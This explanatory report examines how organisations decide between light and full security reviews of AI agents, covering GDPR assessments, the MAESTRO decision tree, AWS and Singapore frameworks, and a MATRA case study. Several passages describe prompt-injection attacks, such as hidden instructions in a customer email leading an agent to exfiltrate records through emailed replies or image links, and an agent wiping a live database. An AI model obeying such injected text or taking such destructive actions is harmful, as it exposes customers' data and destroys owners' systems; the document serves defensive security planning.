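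More often, small firms have to do the same kind of analysis with less paperwork. This is consistent with lawmakers using headcount to judge how much work a firm can manage, rather than how much analysis it needs. It isn't proof, because lawmakers also have to consider costs, lobbying and how many firms a regulator can supervise.

### The GDPR impact assessment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best legal precedent for using risk factors to decide when an analysis is required. An organisation of any size must do a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. In the assessment, the organisation describes the processing, considers whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to people and the measures to address those risks.

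"Likely high risk" is vague, so in 2017 the EU's data protection regulators published guidelines with nine criteria for judging it. Processing that meets two of them usually needs an assessment, and sometimes one is enough. If processing meets two but the organisation decides against an assessment, the organisation should record why.

Suppose a three-person firm in Ireland runs an agent that books patients for a private clinic. The agent reads patients' messages, checks the clinic's calendar, makes or moves bookings and sends confirmations.

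| Criterion | Does the booking agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| Evaluating or scoring people | Not unless it ranks patients, for example by urgency |
| Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Probably not, though refusing an urgent appointment might count |
| Systematic monitoring | No |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Yes, because patients describe their symptoms |
| Large-scale processing | Depends mainly on the number of patients |
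| Matching or combining datasets | Probably not |
| Data about vulnerable people | Yes, because the guidelines include patients |
| Innovative technology or a new use of it | Probably |
| Preventing people from using a right, service or contract | Possibly, if patients can't book any other way |

The agent clearly meets two criteria and probably a third, so the clinic should do an assessment. The clinic is responsible for the assessment because it decides why and how to use the patients' data. The booking firm processes the data on the clinic's behalf and has to help, mainly by explaining what the agent can read and where it sends the data. If the clinic finds a high risk that it can't reduce, it must consult the regulator before starting.

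### What carries over to agents

Several features of the GDPR test would suit a rule for security reviews. Organisations apply the test before the work starts, and the result depends on the processing and the people affected rather than on the number of employees. They can check the criteria in minutes, and if they decide against the longer analysis, they must explain why in writing.

The criteria transfer less well to agents. They concern harm to the people whose data an organisation uses, but an agent can also empty a bank account or delete a company's designs. None of the nine covers whether outsiders can write to the sources the agent reads, or whether an access token can delete the backups. A coding agent that handles no personal data would need no impact assessment, even if it could erase a factory's control software.

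The threshold of two criteria doesn't carry over to agents either. The regulators offered it as a rule of thumb, and nobody has tested whether it is right for agents. Many agents would automatically meet the criterion on innovative technology, so they would need only one more to reach the threshold. A simple count also gives every criterion the same weight, so a trigger such as permanent data loss couldn't require an analysis on its own.

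### The booking firm's other obligations

Ordinary booking isn't a high-risk purpose under the AI Act. The agent could become high-risk if it starts deciding who needs care first, because the list of high-risk uses reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". An agent that offers earlier appointments to patients with worrying symptoms is closer to triage than one that offers the next free slot. The firm could have the agent pass urgent messages to the receptionist.

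If the agent worked for a public health service, the part of the list on access to public services would also be relevant. In the European Commission's examples, a system that evaluates who is eligible for preventive screening is high-risk. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care is not high-risk, provided that nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude people or otherwise influence their access.

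If the clinic is in the United States, the firm would normally be a "business associate" under HIPAA, a contractor that handles patient data. Even with three employees, the firm would need its own risk analysis and a written agreement with the clinic. The FDA's device guidance would probably not apply, because US law excludes software for administrative tasks such as appointment scheduling from the definition of a medical device. If the agent began to suggest diagnoses, the firm would have to check again whether the guidance applies.

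The UK guide is useful to the firm in any country because one of its scenarios is a hospital chatbot that gives general health advice and schedules appointments. For a connection to a booking system, Sotiropoulos recommends narrow permissions and checking what would happen if the agent used its connections in the wrong order. He also suggests listing every connection with its permissions and asking a security specialist what harm the connections could do. A three-person firm could pay a specialist for a few hours of advice without hiring anyone.

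The security and legal analyses may lead to different conclusions. The agent reads strangers' messages, sees private data and changes bookings, so without supervision it has all three Rule of Two properties and needs a full review. If the firm then made patients log in and limited the agent to free slots and the logged-in patient's bookings, a light security review might be enough, but the clinic would still need the impact assessment because patients would still describe their symptoms to the agent.

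A legal duty should trigger a full review when it requires documented analysis of the whole system, as with an FDA application for a cyber device, a high-risk system under the AI Act or a product under the CRA. Half an hour's work is very unlikely to satisfy these requirements. For a narrow agent, a light review may provide the security part of a GDPR assessment or a HIPAA analysis, as long as someone completes the rest.

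### Customers and insurers

A customer may ask for an analysis that no law requires. DORA requires financial firms to manage the risks from their technology suppliers and to include certain terms in their contracts with them, so a small company that sells an agent to a bank should expect questions about security even if DORA doesn't cover the company directly. Organisations that follow ETSI's standard must also investigate their outside providers and should make sure that those providers follow the standard too.

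Before starting a review, the company should find out what the customer will accept. Some customers want to see the threat model, while others want a completed questionnaire, a penetration test report or a certificate. If the company doesn't want to hand over a full list of its weaknesses, it could offer a summary instead.

Insurers often ask about security controls on the application form, and a company can lose its cover if it answers wrongly. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that its customer, International Control Services, had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The two sides agreed to void the policy. A company that tells its insurer that a person approves every payment should check that its AI agent can't make a payment without that approval.

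### Why a compliant agent may still be unsafe

These rules require an organisation to look for risks and deal with them, not to show that none remain. The FDA acknowledges that no device can be completely secure, and ETSI warns that AI systems will keep a higher level of risk even with controls in place. *MAESTRO*, which maps its steps to the AI Act and several standards, cautions that its threat models support compliance but don't guarantee it.

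Each of these requirements also protects only certain interests. HIPAA protects health information, and PCI DSS protects card data. The AI Act's risk management duty covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but only those that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. An agent could satisfy all three and still delete the company's own product designs.

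How much a document proves depends partly on who checks it. FDA staff review a manufacturer's evidence before the device goes on sale. Providers will assess their own systems for most uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act. A GDPR assessment usually stays in the organisation's files, and a regulator may not ask for a HIPAA analysis until after a breach.

Even a careful reviewer who checks only the paperwork can miss a plausible mistake, such as the PocketOS staff's belief about their token.

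## Combining the criteria into a decision

An agent's permissions, possible harm, links to other agents and legal duties can call for different depths of review. For example, a bank's agent might read highly confidential files but be unable to change anything. A solo developer's assistant might face no legal duties but be able to erase a live database. Several organisations have published methods for weighing these criteria, and the methods lead to different conclusions.

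### Whether every agent needs a threat model

Six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance take the broadest position, in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance of May 2026. They recommend threat modelling whenever an organisation plans to deploy an agent, with no exception for small firms or simple agents. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to consider alternatives first, including dropping tasks of little value.

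Others vary the analysis with the agent, but they and the agencies disagree mostly about how deep it should go. A half-hour light review still answers the four questions, so it is a threat model, and an organisation that does one has followed the agencies' advice. The agencies also accept some variation, since they recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility and choosing safeguards to match. On the other side, MAESTRO's *Overview* describes its method as likely overkill only for a simple call to a language model with no tools, memory or autonomy, which isn't an agent.

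There is a more serious disagreement over the advice to stick to low-risk tasks. If everyone followed it, very few agents would need a full review. But the same guidance notes that agents increasingly work in critical infrastructure and defence, so organisations also need a way to handle riskier agents.

### The MAESTRO decision tree

MAESTRO provides a decision tree that gives a definite answer for every agent. The team goes through five questions in order and stops at the first yes. The tree is part of a community playbook, first released in February 2026, that builds on an OWASP guide and a framework from the Cloud Security Alliance.

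| Question | Result if yes | Estimated effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the system business-critical or safety-related? | Full analysis | 2 to 5 days |
| 2. Does it process Confidential or Restricted data? | Full analysis | 2 to 5 days |
| 3. Is it externally facing, with public users or connections for partners? | Standard analysis | 1 to 2 days |
| 4. Does it operate with full autonomy, with no human in the loop? | Standard analysis | 1 to 2 days |
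| 5. Is it a multi-agent system? | Standard analysis of every layer | 1 to 2 days |
| No to all five | Lightweight analysis | 2 to 4 hours |

The full and standard analyses both take at least a day and cover all ten phases of the playbook, so either one counts as a full review. A yes on any one of the criteria therefore rules out a light review.

The answers depend on definitions in MAESTRO's *Templates*. Data is Confidential if disclosing it would have a significant business impact, and Restricted if disclosure would have a severe safety or regulatory impact. A critical system is one that affects revenue or safety. An agent is fully autonomous only if it acts without human oversight. If a person can intervene, the agent counts as "human-in-loop" even when nobody approves its actions beforehand. The answer to the fourth question could therefore be no even for an agent that can delete a database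 in nine seconds, as PocketOS's did, because its user could intervene.

The tree is quick to use and avoids the problems of multiplying scores. Its main weakness is that none of the five questions directly covers write access or untrusted input. The third question only partly makes up for this, because an assistant that serves only employees may still read public web pages.

The gap matters because the lightweight analysis skips the playbook's separate phases on attackers, trust boundaries and the movement of valuable data, where a team would normally trace an outsider's text through the system. The playbook's thirty-minute version does at least sort parts of the system into trusted and untrusted zones.

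The playbook also uses an older version of the framework. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review in June, has ten architectural layers, while the playbook has seven. This difference affects the playbook's instructions on which layers to analyse, but not the five questions.

### AWS, Singapore and OpenAI

*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), sorts agents into four scopes by their agency and autonomy. Agency is the range of actions an agent may take, and autonomy is how far it decides and acts without a person. AWS illustrates the scopes with an agent that helps arrange meetings.

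| Scope | What the agent may do | Meeting example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Read information, following fixed steps that a person starts | It finds free times, and the employee books the meeting |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Make changes that a person has approved | It proposes a time and sends the invitation once the employee agrees |
| 3. Supervised agency | Act without further approval after a person starts it | It books the best time itself |
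| 4. Full agency | Start work on its own | It learns from a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books a time |

AWS uses the scopes to choose security controls, not to set the length of a review. An agent in scope 2 needs a secure approval process, for example, while one in scope 3 needs an automatic way to stop runaway work. AWS recommends threat modelling as a high priority for agents in general.

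Agency and autonomy rise together across the four scopes, although AWS points out that an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, an agent that can access every company system but needs approval for each action doesn't fit clearly into any scope. The sensitivity of the data doesn't affect the scope. An agent that reads hospital records and one that reads canteen menus both belong in scope 1 if neither can change anything. In a shorter summary, *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, AWS does recommend stronger memory protection for sensitive data. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) proposes adding more dimensions to the matrix.

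The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers more of the relevant facts and divides them into two groups. Access to sensitive data, the power to write as well as read, and actions that are hard to reverse increase the impact of a failure. Autonomy, complex tasks and exposure to untrusted data make a failure more likely. An agent run by another company also carries more risk, because the organisation using it may not be able to see how it works.

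IMDA recommends threat modelling to make the risk assessment more rigorous. It also recommends taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through the system to see what it can influence. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency recommends both methods too, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI*. But IMDA doesn't specify when a longer analysis is needed, so two careful teams could list the same facts and choose different depths of analysis.

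Some companies have set their own thresholds. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels of agency, according to an IMDA case study. Agents at the lower levels go through a light approval process, those at the middle levels need an AI impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to architecture review, with testing where appropriate. A rule based on headcount would have sent all its agents through the longest process.

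OpenAI says that before a company increases an agent's reach, it should document credible failures and abuses, what can influence the agent's decisions, and which sensitive actions need approval. Those notes would amount to a light threat model. OpenAI calls this step an expansion gate, and a team that took the name literally might skip it for an agent that had broad access from the first day. It is safer to treat the first launch as an expansion also.

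### Four agents, different answers

Four examples show where these schemes disagree:

- A large bank's summariser reads confidential files and shows a summary to the employee who asked for it.
- A solo developer's assistant can change the live system, including its database.
- A coding agent reads bug reports that anyone can submit and opens draft changes, which a person must approve before they become part of the program.
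- Three linked agents read suppliers' invoices, check them against orders and pay them.

| Agent | Australian Signals Directorate | MAESTRO tree | AWS scope | Rule of Two properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank summariser | Advises against it, because the data is sensitive | Full analysis | 1 | B, plus A if outsiders wrote any of the files |
| Solo developer's assistant | Advises against it, because a mistake could do serious damage | Full or lightweight, depending on what counts as the system | 3, or 2 if the developer approves each change | B and C, plus A if it reads the web |
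| Bug-report agent | Probably acceptable | Standard or lightweight, depending on whether people who report bugs count as users | 2 | A and C, plus B if it can reach secrets or private code |
| Invoice agents | Advises against them, because they move money | Full analysis | 3, or 4 if an arriving invoice starts the work | A, B and C as a group |

The criteria differ most on the bank summariser. MAESTRO's second question assigns it the longest analysis because of its data, while AWS puts it in the lowest scope because it can't change anything. Neither fact settles the matter, because a leak also requires a way for the data to get out. If the summary goes only to an employee who may open the same files, an outsider gains little. But if the summariser's account can open files that the employee can't, it could become a confused deputy. The software that displays the summary could also leak data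 if it automatically loads images from web addresses in the text.

Another of IMDA's case studies describes a real system of this kind. Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, uses agents to read clients' tax submissions, company reports and property documents and to draft a memo on where a client's wealth came from. The agents can't start work themselves or make decisions, and people check the results. Clients supply the documents, so a dishonest client could hide instructions in one to make the memo more favourable. The main danger would then be that the bank trusted a false memo, so the human check matters more than any limit on sending data.

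For the solo developer, the result depends on what "system" means in MAESTRO's first question. If it means the assistant, which is an internal convenience tool, two to four hours of analysis may be enough. If it means the live product, which brings in all the revenue, the tree calls for two to five days. Asking directly about write access would avoid the confusion.

The bug-report agent resembles an example from OpenAI in which a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a private code repository. The repository contains instructions to install an unapproved component and turn off a security test. The repository's rules block these unsafe changes, and the agent can propose a fix but can't merge it into the program. The agent may waste time or suggest something harmful, but the harm won't reach customers.

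Public bug reports make it easier for an attacker to plant such text, and some harm can happen before anyone approves a merge. In a public repository, anyone can read a draft as soon as the agent opens it, so a password in the draft has leaked before a reviewer sees it. Some repositories also run automatic tests on new drafts, so the agent's code runs before anyone has approved it. A light review is enough only if neither the agent nor the tests can reach anything secret.

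The schemes mostly agree about the invoice agents. Even a team that answered no to MAESTRO's first four questions would need a standard analysis because there is more than one agent.

### A combined rule

The following rule is a synthesis of these schemes and the criteria in the preceding sections. No agency or standards body has adopted it, and nobody has tested it on a large number of agents. An agent needs a full review if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

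1. Does a law, regulator or contract require a documented analysis of the whole system?
2. Does the agent, alone or together with agents linked to it, have all three Rule of Two properties without independent approval of what it changes or sends?
3. Could it complete a harm greater than the organisation has agreed to tolerate?
4. Could an outsider's text or one agent's authority pass to another agent and cause harm beyond that tolerance, or could another organisation's agent influence what it does?

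If all four answers are no, a light review is enough. If nobody knows an answer, the team should treat it as a yes until someone finds out. The third question also covers a shell with access to live credentials, a credential that is far too broad, and the power to commit the organisation to a contract, because the team can't put a reliable upper limit on the harm in any of these cases.

The team needs an inventory and an estimate of harm to answer the last three questions, so every agent gets at least a light review. This satisfies the Five Eyes agencies' recommendation. When the answer is yes, the full review can continue from the same notes, so little work is wasted.

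Compared with the MAESTRO tree, the rule gives more weight to what an agent can do and less to labels. Confidential data doesn't require a full review if it can't leave the system, and multiple agents don't require one if they can't pass each other anything dangerous. Write access and untrusted input now count directly. Because one yes is enough to require a full review, a low score on something else can't cancel out a serious danger.

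| Agent | Triggers | Review | Changes that would allow a light review, or keep it sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank summariser | None, if it respects each employee's access and can't send data out | Light | Keep those two limits in place |
| Solo developer's assistant | Permanent loss of live data | Full | Let it work only on a copy with invented data, and have the developer put changes live |
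| Bug-report agent | None, if it can't reach secrets and a person approves each merge | Light | Run the agent and the automatic tests in a sandbox |
| Invoice agents | All three properties, large payments, and outsiders' text passing between agents | Full | Pass only fixed fields between agents, and have a person approve each payment in the bank's own system |

The bank would still have to check the first question, because financial rules might require more analysis than the agent's permissions do.

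### Reducing the agent instead

As the last column of the table shows, the organisation can instead remove access until no trigger for a full review remains, then do a light review of the reduced agent. For the solo developer, setting up a copy of the database might take an afternoon, compared with several days for a full review. AWS and the Australian Signals Directorate also recommend beginning with a reduced agent. AWS advises starting in scope 1 or 2, and the Directorate recommends increasing access in phases.

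An organisation can treat some actions more strictly than others. Dayos, an automation company featured in IMDA's framework, scored each type of request to its own IT-support agent instead of scoring the agent as a whole. It considered how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
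|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Handle them without an engineer, with later audits of a sample |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, corrections to accounting categories | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes, changes to live software | Nothing |

This approach kept most of the benefit while removing the most dangerous actions. However, Dayos classes the first group as fully reversible, which seems too generous for access requests. If the agent grants access to an impostor, the company can revoke it later but can't recover files the impostor has already copied, and an audit would find the mistake only after the copying. The team should judge reversibility by everything that could happen before someone corrects the action.

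Reduction requires tested limits outside the model. It usually can't remove a legal duty, although changing the agent's purpose sometimes can. A team also can't avoid the rule by splitting a dangerous agent into several that look harmless, because the second question applies to linked agents as a group.

Some agents stop being useful when they lose access. If the invoice agents save money only because nobody has to approve routine payments, the company should keep those payments automatic and do the full review.

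### False alarms and misses

A rule can fail by requiring a full review of an agent that couldn't do much harm, or by allowing a light review of one that could. Suppose an organisation has 40 agents, of which 30 handle confidential data and the other ten get a no to all of MAESTRO's questions. MAESTRO would require a full review for 30 agents, while the combined rule would require one for only ten, because only ten of the 40 have a trigger. If a full review takes 3.5 days and a light one takes 3 hours, reviewing all 40 would take 105 days plus 30 hours under MAESTRO, and 35 days plus 90 hours under the combined rule.

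| Rule | Full reviews | Light reviews | Total working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO tree | 30 | 10 | About 109 |
| Combined rule | 10 | 30 | About 46 |

These numbers are invented, and the saving is worthwhile only if the 20 agents that move to a light review have no route to serious harm. But false alarms delay other reviews as well as wasting time. A single reviewer would need about five months to complete the first programme, and some teams might launch without waiting. The agents that most need attention could also be reviewed last.

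The combined rule could miss a dangerous agent, as the incidents described earlier show. If the PocketOS staff had answered from memory, they would probably have said no to all four questions, because they were wrong about their token. The rule therefore depends on the quality of the inventory, as the MAESTRO tree does.

The rule might have missed the Meta incident even with a perfect inventory, because the harm happened only when an employee followed the agent's advice. The third question excludes harm that needs another independent decision, and the employee's choice looks like one. A stricter team could choose not to count a decision as independent when people routinely follow the agent's advice without checking it. That would catch more cases like Meta's but also cover many ordinary chatbots. A reasonable compromise is to apply the stricter test only where bad advice could cause serious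 harm, as with advice on security settings or medicine.

Likelihood also plays little part in the combined rule, although it makes up half of IMDA's assessment. An agent that follows a fixed procedure and reads only internal text is less likely to go wrong than one that plans its own work from public web pages, but both need a full review if they can wipe out the same irreplaceable data. Some of these full reviews will be unnecessary and waste days of work, but skipping one that was needed can lead to the loss of everything the agent is able to destroy.

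### Who should decide

The people who build an agent know the most about it, so they should write the first answers. They also want to launch it, so someone else should check those answers and have the authority to require a full review. IMDA suggests that senior leaders set the permitted uses and the approach to risk, while the security team does the threat modelling. In another IMDA case study, on PwC Singapore, the owner of each use remains accountable for it, and a separate technology risk team advises on controls.

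The person who set the tolerance for harm should also sign the decision. If the builders and the checker disagree, the organisation should do the full review or reduce what the agent can do. If it chooses a light review, it should record the four answers and the evidence for each, so that someone can later see which belief was wrong.

An AI agent can help with the paperwork but shouldn't make the decision. The MAESTRO playbook can run as an agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where it collects the answers to the five questions and chooses the depth of analysis. It relies on the team's answers, so any mistakes in them would carry into the result. The playbook's template for AI-generated threat models requires a qualified security professional to review them before anyone uses them for real decisions. The team should also check that it is allowed to share system descriptions and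 code excerpts, because the tool sends them to Anthropic.

A solo developer has no colleague to check the answers. The developer could pay an outside specialist to review the inventory for an hour, or ask another developer to look for a credential it leaves out. If neither is possible, the safest choice is to keep the assistant away from the live system.

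## What a full review involves, costs and finds

A solo developer who wants an AI assistant to work on a live system needs a full review. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) works through one for such an assistant. The developer in the example is imaginary, but the agent, OpenClaw, is a real open-source personal assistant.

The developer runs an online booking platform alone. OpenClaw takes instructions over the messaging app Telegram and reads and answers customers' support email. It can run shell commands, browse the web and edit files on the developer's computer. Its sandbox is off, which is the default. Its working folder contains the platform's source code and a settings file with credentials for the live database. Under the combined rule, this agent gets a yes for both its Rule of Two properties and the harm it could do.

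### Assets, impacts and attack trees

The review starts with a data flow diagram, which Van hamme and colleagues use to list seven assets. Most people would expect six of them: credentials, messaging accounts, the working folder, the agent's memory, the agent itself and the database. The seventh is the platform's customers, because an attacker who controlled the agent could write to them in the developer's name and trick them into giving up their passwords.

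The developer then rates how bad it would be if someone exposed each asset, altered it or made it unavailable. Low means limited harm and an easy recovery. Moderate means recovery takes effort and extra resources, and High means major disruption or losses, with a slow or impossible recovery. This produces nine scenarios, eight of them rated High. Since impact alone doesn't show where to start, the developer spends the rest of the analysis estimating how likely each scenario is.

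For each scenario, the reviewers draw an attack tree, a diagram with the bad outcome at the top and the ways of causing it branching out below. To steal customer records, an attacker has to steer the agent and then get the data out. Under each step, the tree lists the routes that exist in this setup. For example, a customer might steer the agent with instructions hidden in an email attachment, and the agent might then send the data out by email.

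The reviewers rate each route as Low, Moderate or High, depending on whether the attacker has the necessary skill and whether existing controls would stop the attempt. They then combine the ratings in two steps:

- An objective is as likely as its easiest route, because the attacker needs only one that works.
- The whole scenario is as likely as its hardest objective, because the attacker has to achieve all of them.

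A scenario's risk score is its likelihood multiplied by its impact, each rated 1 (Low), 2 (Moderate) or 3 (High), so the highest possible score is 9.

### The customer data leak

In the leak scenario, a malicious customer sends a support email with hidden instructions. The agent reads it, searches the database for other customers' records and sends them to the attacker.

| | Default | Sandbox | Sandbox, email allow-list and output cleaning |
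|---|---|---|---|
| Steering the agent | High | High | High |
| Getting the data out | High | High | Low |
| Likelihood of the leak | High | High | Low |
| Impact | High | High | High |
| Risk | 9 | 9 | 3 |

The sandbox has no network access, so a shell command inside it can't send the records to the attacker's server. But OpenClaw's messaging tool runs outside the sandbox, and the agent can still email the records. It can also put them in the web address of an image in its Telegram reply. Telegram loads the image without anyone clicking, which sends the records to the attacker's server. The score stays at 9 because it depends on the easiest route, and the sandbox leaves these two easy routes open.

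An allow-list limits the addresses the agent can email, and output cleaning removes or rewrites web addresses that contain data. Together with the sandbox, these controls reduce the score to 3. The likelihood of steering the agent stays High because reading strangers' email is part of its job.

The final score looks too optimistic. The attacker is a customer, and a support agent has to answer customers. If the allow-list includes them, the agent can send the stolen records back to the attacker in its reply. To prevent this, the developer would have to approve each reply or limit the agent to the records of the customer it is answering. OpenClaw's browser also runs outside the sandbox, and neither added control would obviously stop it from leaking data by opening an attacker's web address with the data in it.

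A half-hour review would probably have spotted the basic danger, since one agent reads strangers' emails, has access to private data and can send messages. It might also have recommended a sandbox and stopped there. The longer analysis is useful here mainly because it tests the proposed fix against every attack route and shows that it doesn't work.

### The mistaken database update

Another scenario has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the payment condition, so it cancels paid bookings too. Customers receive cancellation notices, and the payment software tries to refund completed purchases.

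This harm also requires two things: the agent has to write a wrong command, and the command has to take effect. Van hamme and colleagues rate the likelihood of the first as Moderate. They rate the second as High because the agent can change anything in the database. The lower rating, Moderate, gives a risk of 2 × 3 = 6. If the agent has read-only access to the database, the command almost certainly fails, and the risk falls to 3.

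Read-only access helps only if the agent can't find a more powerful credential, and the settings file in its working folder may contain one. PocketOS lost its database in a similar way. Read-only access also prevents the cancellation the developer wanted. Van hamme and colleagues suggest instead that the database hold the change until a person confirms it.

The score of 6 also depends on the choice to give each scenario its highest impact rating, whatever the cause. In the case study, accidental damage to the database has only a Moderate impact, while deliberate damage has a High one. With the Moderate rating, the scores would be 4 and 2 instead of 6 and 3.

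All these scores are expert judgements, which Van hamme and colleagues didn't test against real incidents. They acknowledge that the scoring rule may underestimate risk when several moderately likely routes combine, and that they have applied the method to only one system, which has a single agent. The fall from 9 to 3 is therefore best read as a record of which routes the reviewers think they have closed.

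### MAESTRO's layers and phases

MATRA starts from the worst outcomes and works backwards. MAESTRO, the framework behind the decision tree described earlier, instead works through the system part by part, dividing an agent and its surroundings into seven layers (Huang, 2025, *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*). The examples below come from the playbook's *Worked Example*, a review of an imaginary customer support agent.

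| Layer | What it covers | Example threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation model | The language model | A customer's message overrides the company's instructions |
| 2. Data operations | Documents and databases that the agent draws on | Someone plants false advice in the help pages |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software that runs the agent and its tools | The agent creates bogus support tickets |
| 4. Deployment infrastructure | Servers, networks and storage | A flood of questions runs up a huge bill |
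| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs, monitoring and human review | Tired reviewers approve bad replies |
| 6. Security and compliance | Logins, permissions and secret keys | A key appears in a log file |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, other agents and outside services | An attacker uses the agent to send customers to a phishing site |

The *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* applies these layers in a ten-phase review. The first five phases establish the business context, the architecture, the likely attackers, the trust boundaries and the movement of valuable data. In the sixth, the team lists threats for each layer and then looks for attacks that cross layers. In the seventh, it plans fixes. It then checks the source code for those fixes, records the remaining risk with an owner and a review date, and produces the final documents.

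Huang argues that STRIDE doesn't adequately cover unpredictable decisions, poisoned training data or interactions between agents. An experienced team could fit many of these under STRIDE's existing headings, for instance by treating poisoned data as tampering. The layers are more useful as reminders for people who might not think of reviewer fatigue as a security problem. The code check is a more substantial addition, because a documented fix doesn't protect anyone until it is implemented.

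The worked example lists 18 threats, three of which cross layers. That isn't many more than the 10 to 15 that the playbook expects from a thirty-minute session, and some of the 18 overlap. For example, three describe attackers misusing the agent's connection to the customer database in similar ways. But a quick session could easily miss some of the others. In one, the company deletes a customer's data from the main database at the customer's request but leaves a copy in the index that the agent searches. Someone has to follow the data through the system to find that copy.

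### What studies of threat modelling have found

None of this shows how well a review works in practice. *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) notes that few studies have examined how organisations use threat modelling. The most detailed measurements come from studies of students and predate AI agents.

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, reports on 57 master's students who used STRIDE to analyse a digital publishing system for newspapers. In the first two years, ten teams analysed a version with no security controls. In the third year, four teams analysed a version with logins and access rules. Two of the researchers checked the first ten teams' reports against the threats in Microsoft's catalogue that applied to the system, and one of them checked the other four.

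The study measured precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, and recall, the share of applicable threats that a team found.

| Average per team | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Working time, all members combined | 25 hours | 74 hours |
| Correct threats per hour, before writing them up | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The first ten teams each spent the equivalent of about three working days, which is typical of a full review. Most of the threats they reported were correct, but they missed nearly two-thirds of the applicable ones. Results varied widely between teams. One found 53 threats and missed two, but also reported 15 incorrect ones, while another found eight and missed 52.

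Teams that spent longer didn't find more correct threats. Ten teams are too few to prove that time makes no difference, but the result is a reason not to assume that a five-day review must be better than a three-day one. The students seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Most found the method fairly easy, but teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more of them.

Professionals might do better than the students in this study, and a different system might give different results. Recall also counts every threat equally, so a team that missed two-thirds of the threats may still have found the most damaging ones.

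*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a small industrial study, compared a team of automotive professionals using STRIDE with another using eSTRIDE, a variant that puts the most serious risks first. The STRIDE team documented 27 threats, but 15 of the descriptions had too little information to assess. The eSTRIDE team documented only 13, all of them correct, and found eight high-priority threats to the other team's four. The teams worked at similar speeds, finding 3 correct threats an hour with STRIDE and 2.6 with eSTRIDE. Because only one team used each method, the difference could easily come from the people involved. Still, the study gives some support to starting with the worst outcomes, as MATRA does, and shows why a long list of threats is poor evidence of a good review.

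The exact version of STRIDE may matter less. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) found no significant difference in precision or productivity between analysing a system part by part and analysing it interaction by interaction, though it didn't establish that the two were equivalent.

The best field evidence comes from New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems. *The Battle for New York*, by Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, describes a one-hour class that taught 25 Cyber Command staff a method called Center of Gravity. Each person then applied the method to their own work by identifying the asset it most depended on, considering what could disable that asset, and planning how to protect it. This took an average of 37 minutes.

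The staff proposed 147 security measures. They said about a third were new, another third improved on existing measures, and the rest were already in place. Two senior leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats they described, but only 16 had enough detail for staff to carry them out immediately.

Stevens and colleagues checked the results after 120 days:

- New monitoring on 1,331 machines had detected 541 intrusion attempts, which staff verified and responded to.
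- Multi-factor authentication had stopped attackers from taking over five privileged accounts.
- Outside researchers, whom the city had invited to look for flaws, had found three in a public web server.

These are much better outcomes to measure than the number of threats on a list. However, the study had no comparison group, and the city might have adopted some of these measures anyway, since multi-factor authentication was already standard advice. The volunteers may also have been more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

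The New York sessions were short enough to count as light reviews, so the study supports doing some threat modelling but can't show what another three days would have added. The other studies can't show this either, because none of them compared incident counts after a light and a full review of the same system.

### Threat models written by AI

Most of the cost of a full review is skilled people's time, and software can now do some of the work. AWS, for example, offers a tool that reads design documents or source code and lists threats, each with a severity rating, a STRIDE category and a recommendation. A person still has to review each threat and mark it as resolved or dismissed.

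Some published tests of AI in threat modelling cover only the labelling of known threats, which is a small part of the job and much easier than finding unknown threats in a real system. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) and *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) each tested whether language models could choose the right STRIDE category for six known threats.

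In *ASTRIDE*, Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025) trained models to find threats in diagrams of AI agents. They used about 1,200 synthetic examples and describe the result as accurate. Their first evidence is that the models' errors fell during training, which shows that the models learned the synthetic examples, but not that an experienced reviewer would agree with the models about a real agent.

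*ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that reads an application's source code and draws attack trees. The system produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application across seven sample applications. A panel of language models rated the threats, trees and proposed fixes at 0.63 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system also matched attack steps to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, but the panel rated only 29% of those matches as defensible. When the system's underlying model was instead given a single request, 63% of its matches were rated as defensible. The single request also did at least as well on the quality of individual items, although the full system had broader coverage.

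Leo and colleagues had human experts review some of the work, but the scores came mainly from AI judges. They say the results need expert review before production use. If an expert spends two minutes on each of 240 attack steps, checking them takes eight hours. Writing the analysis without the tool would take several days.

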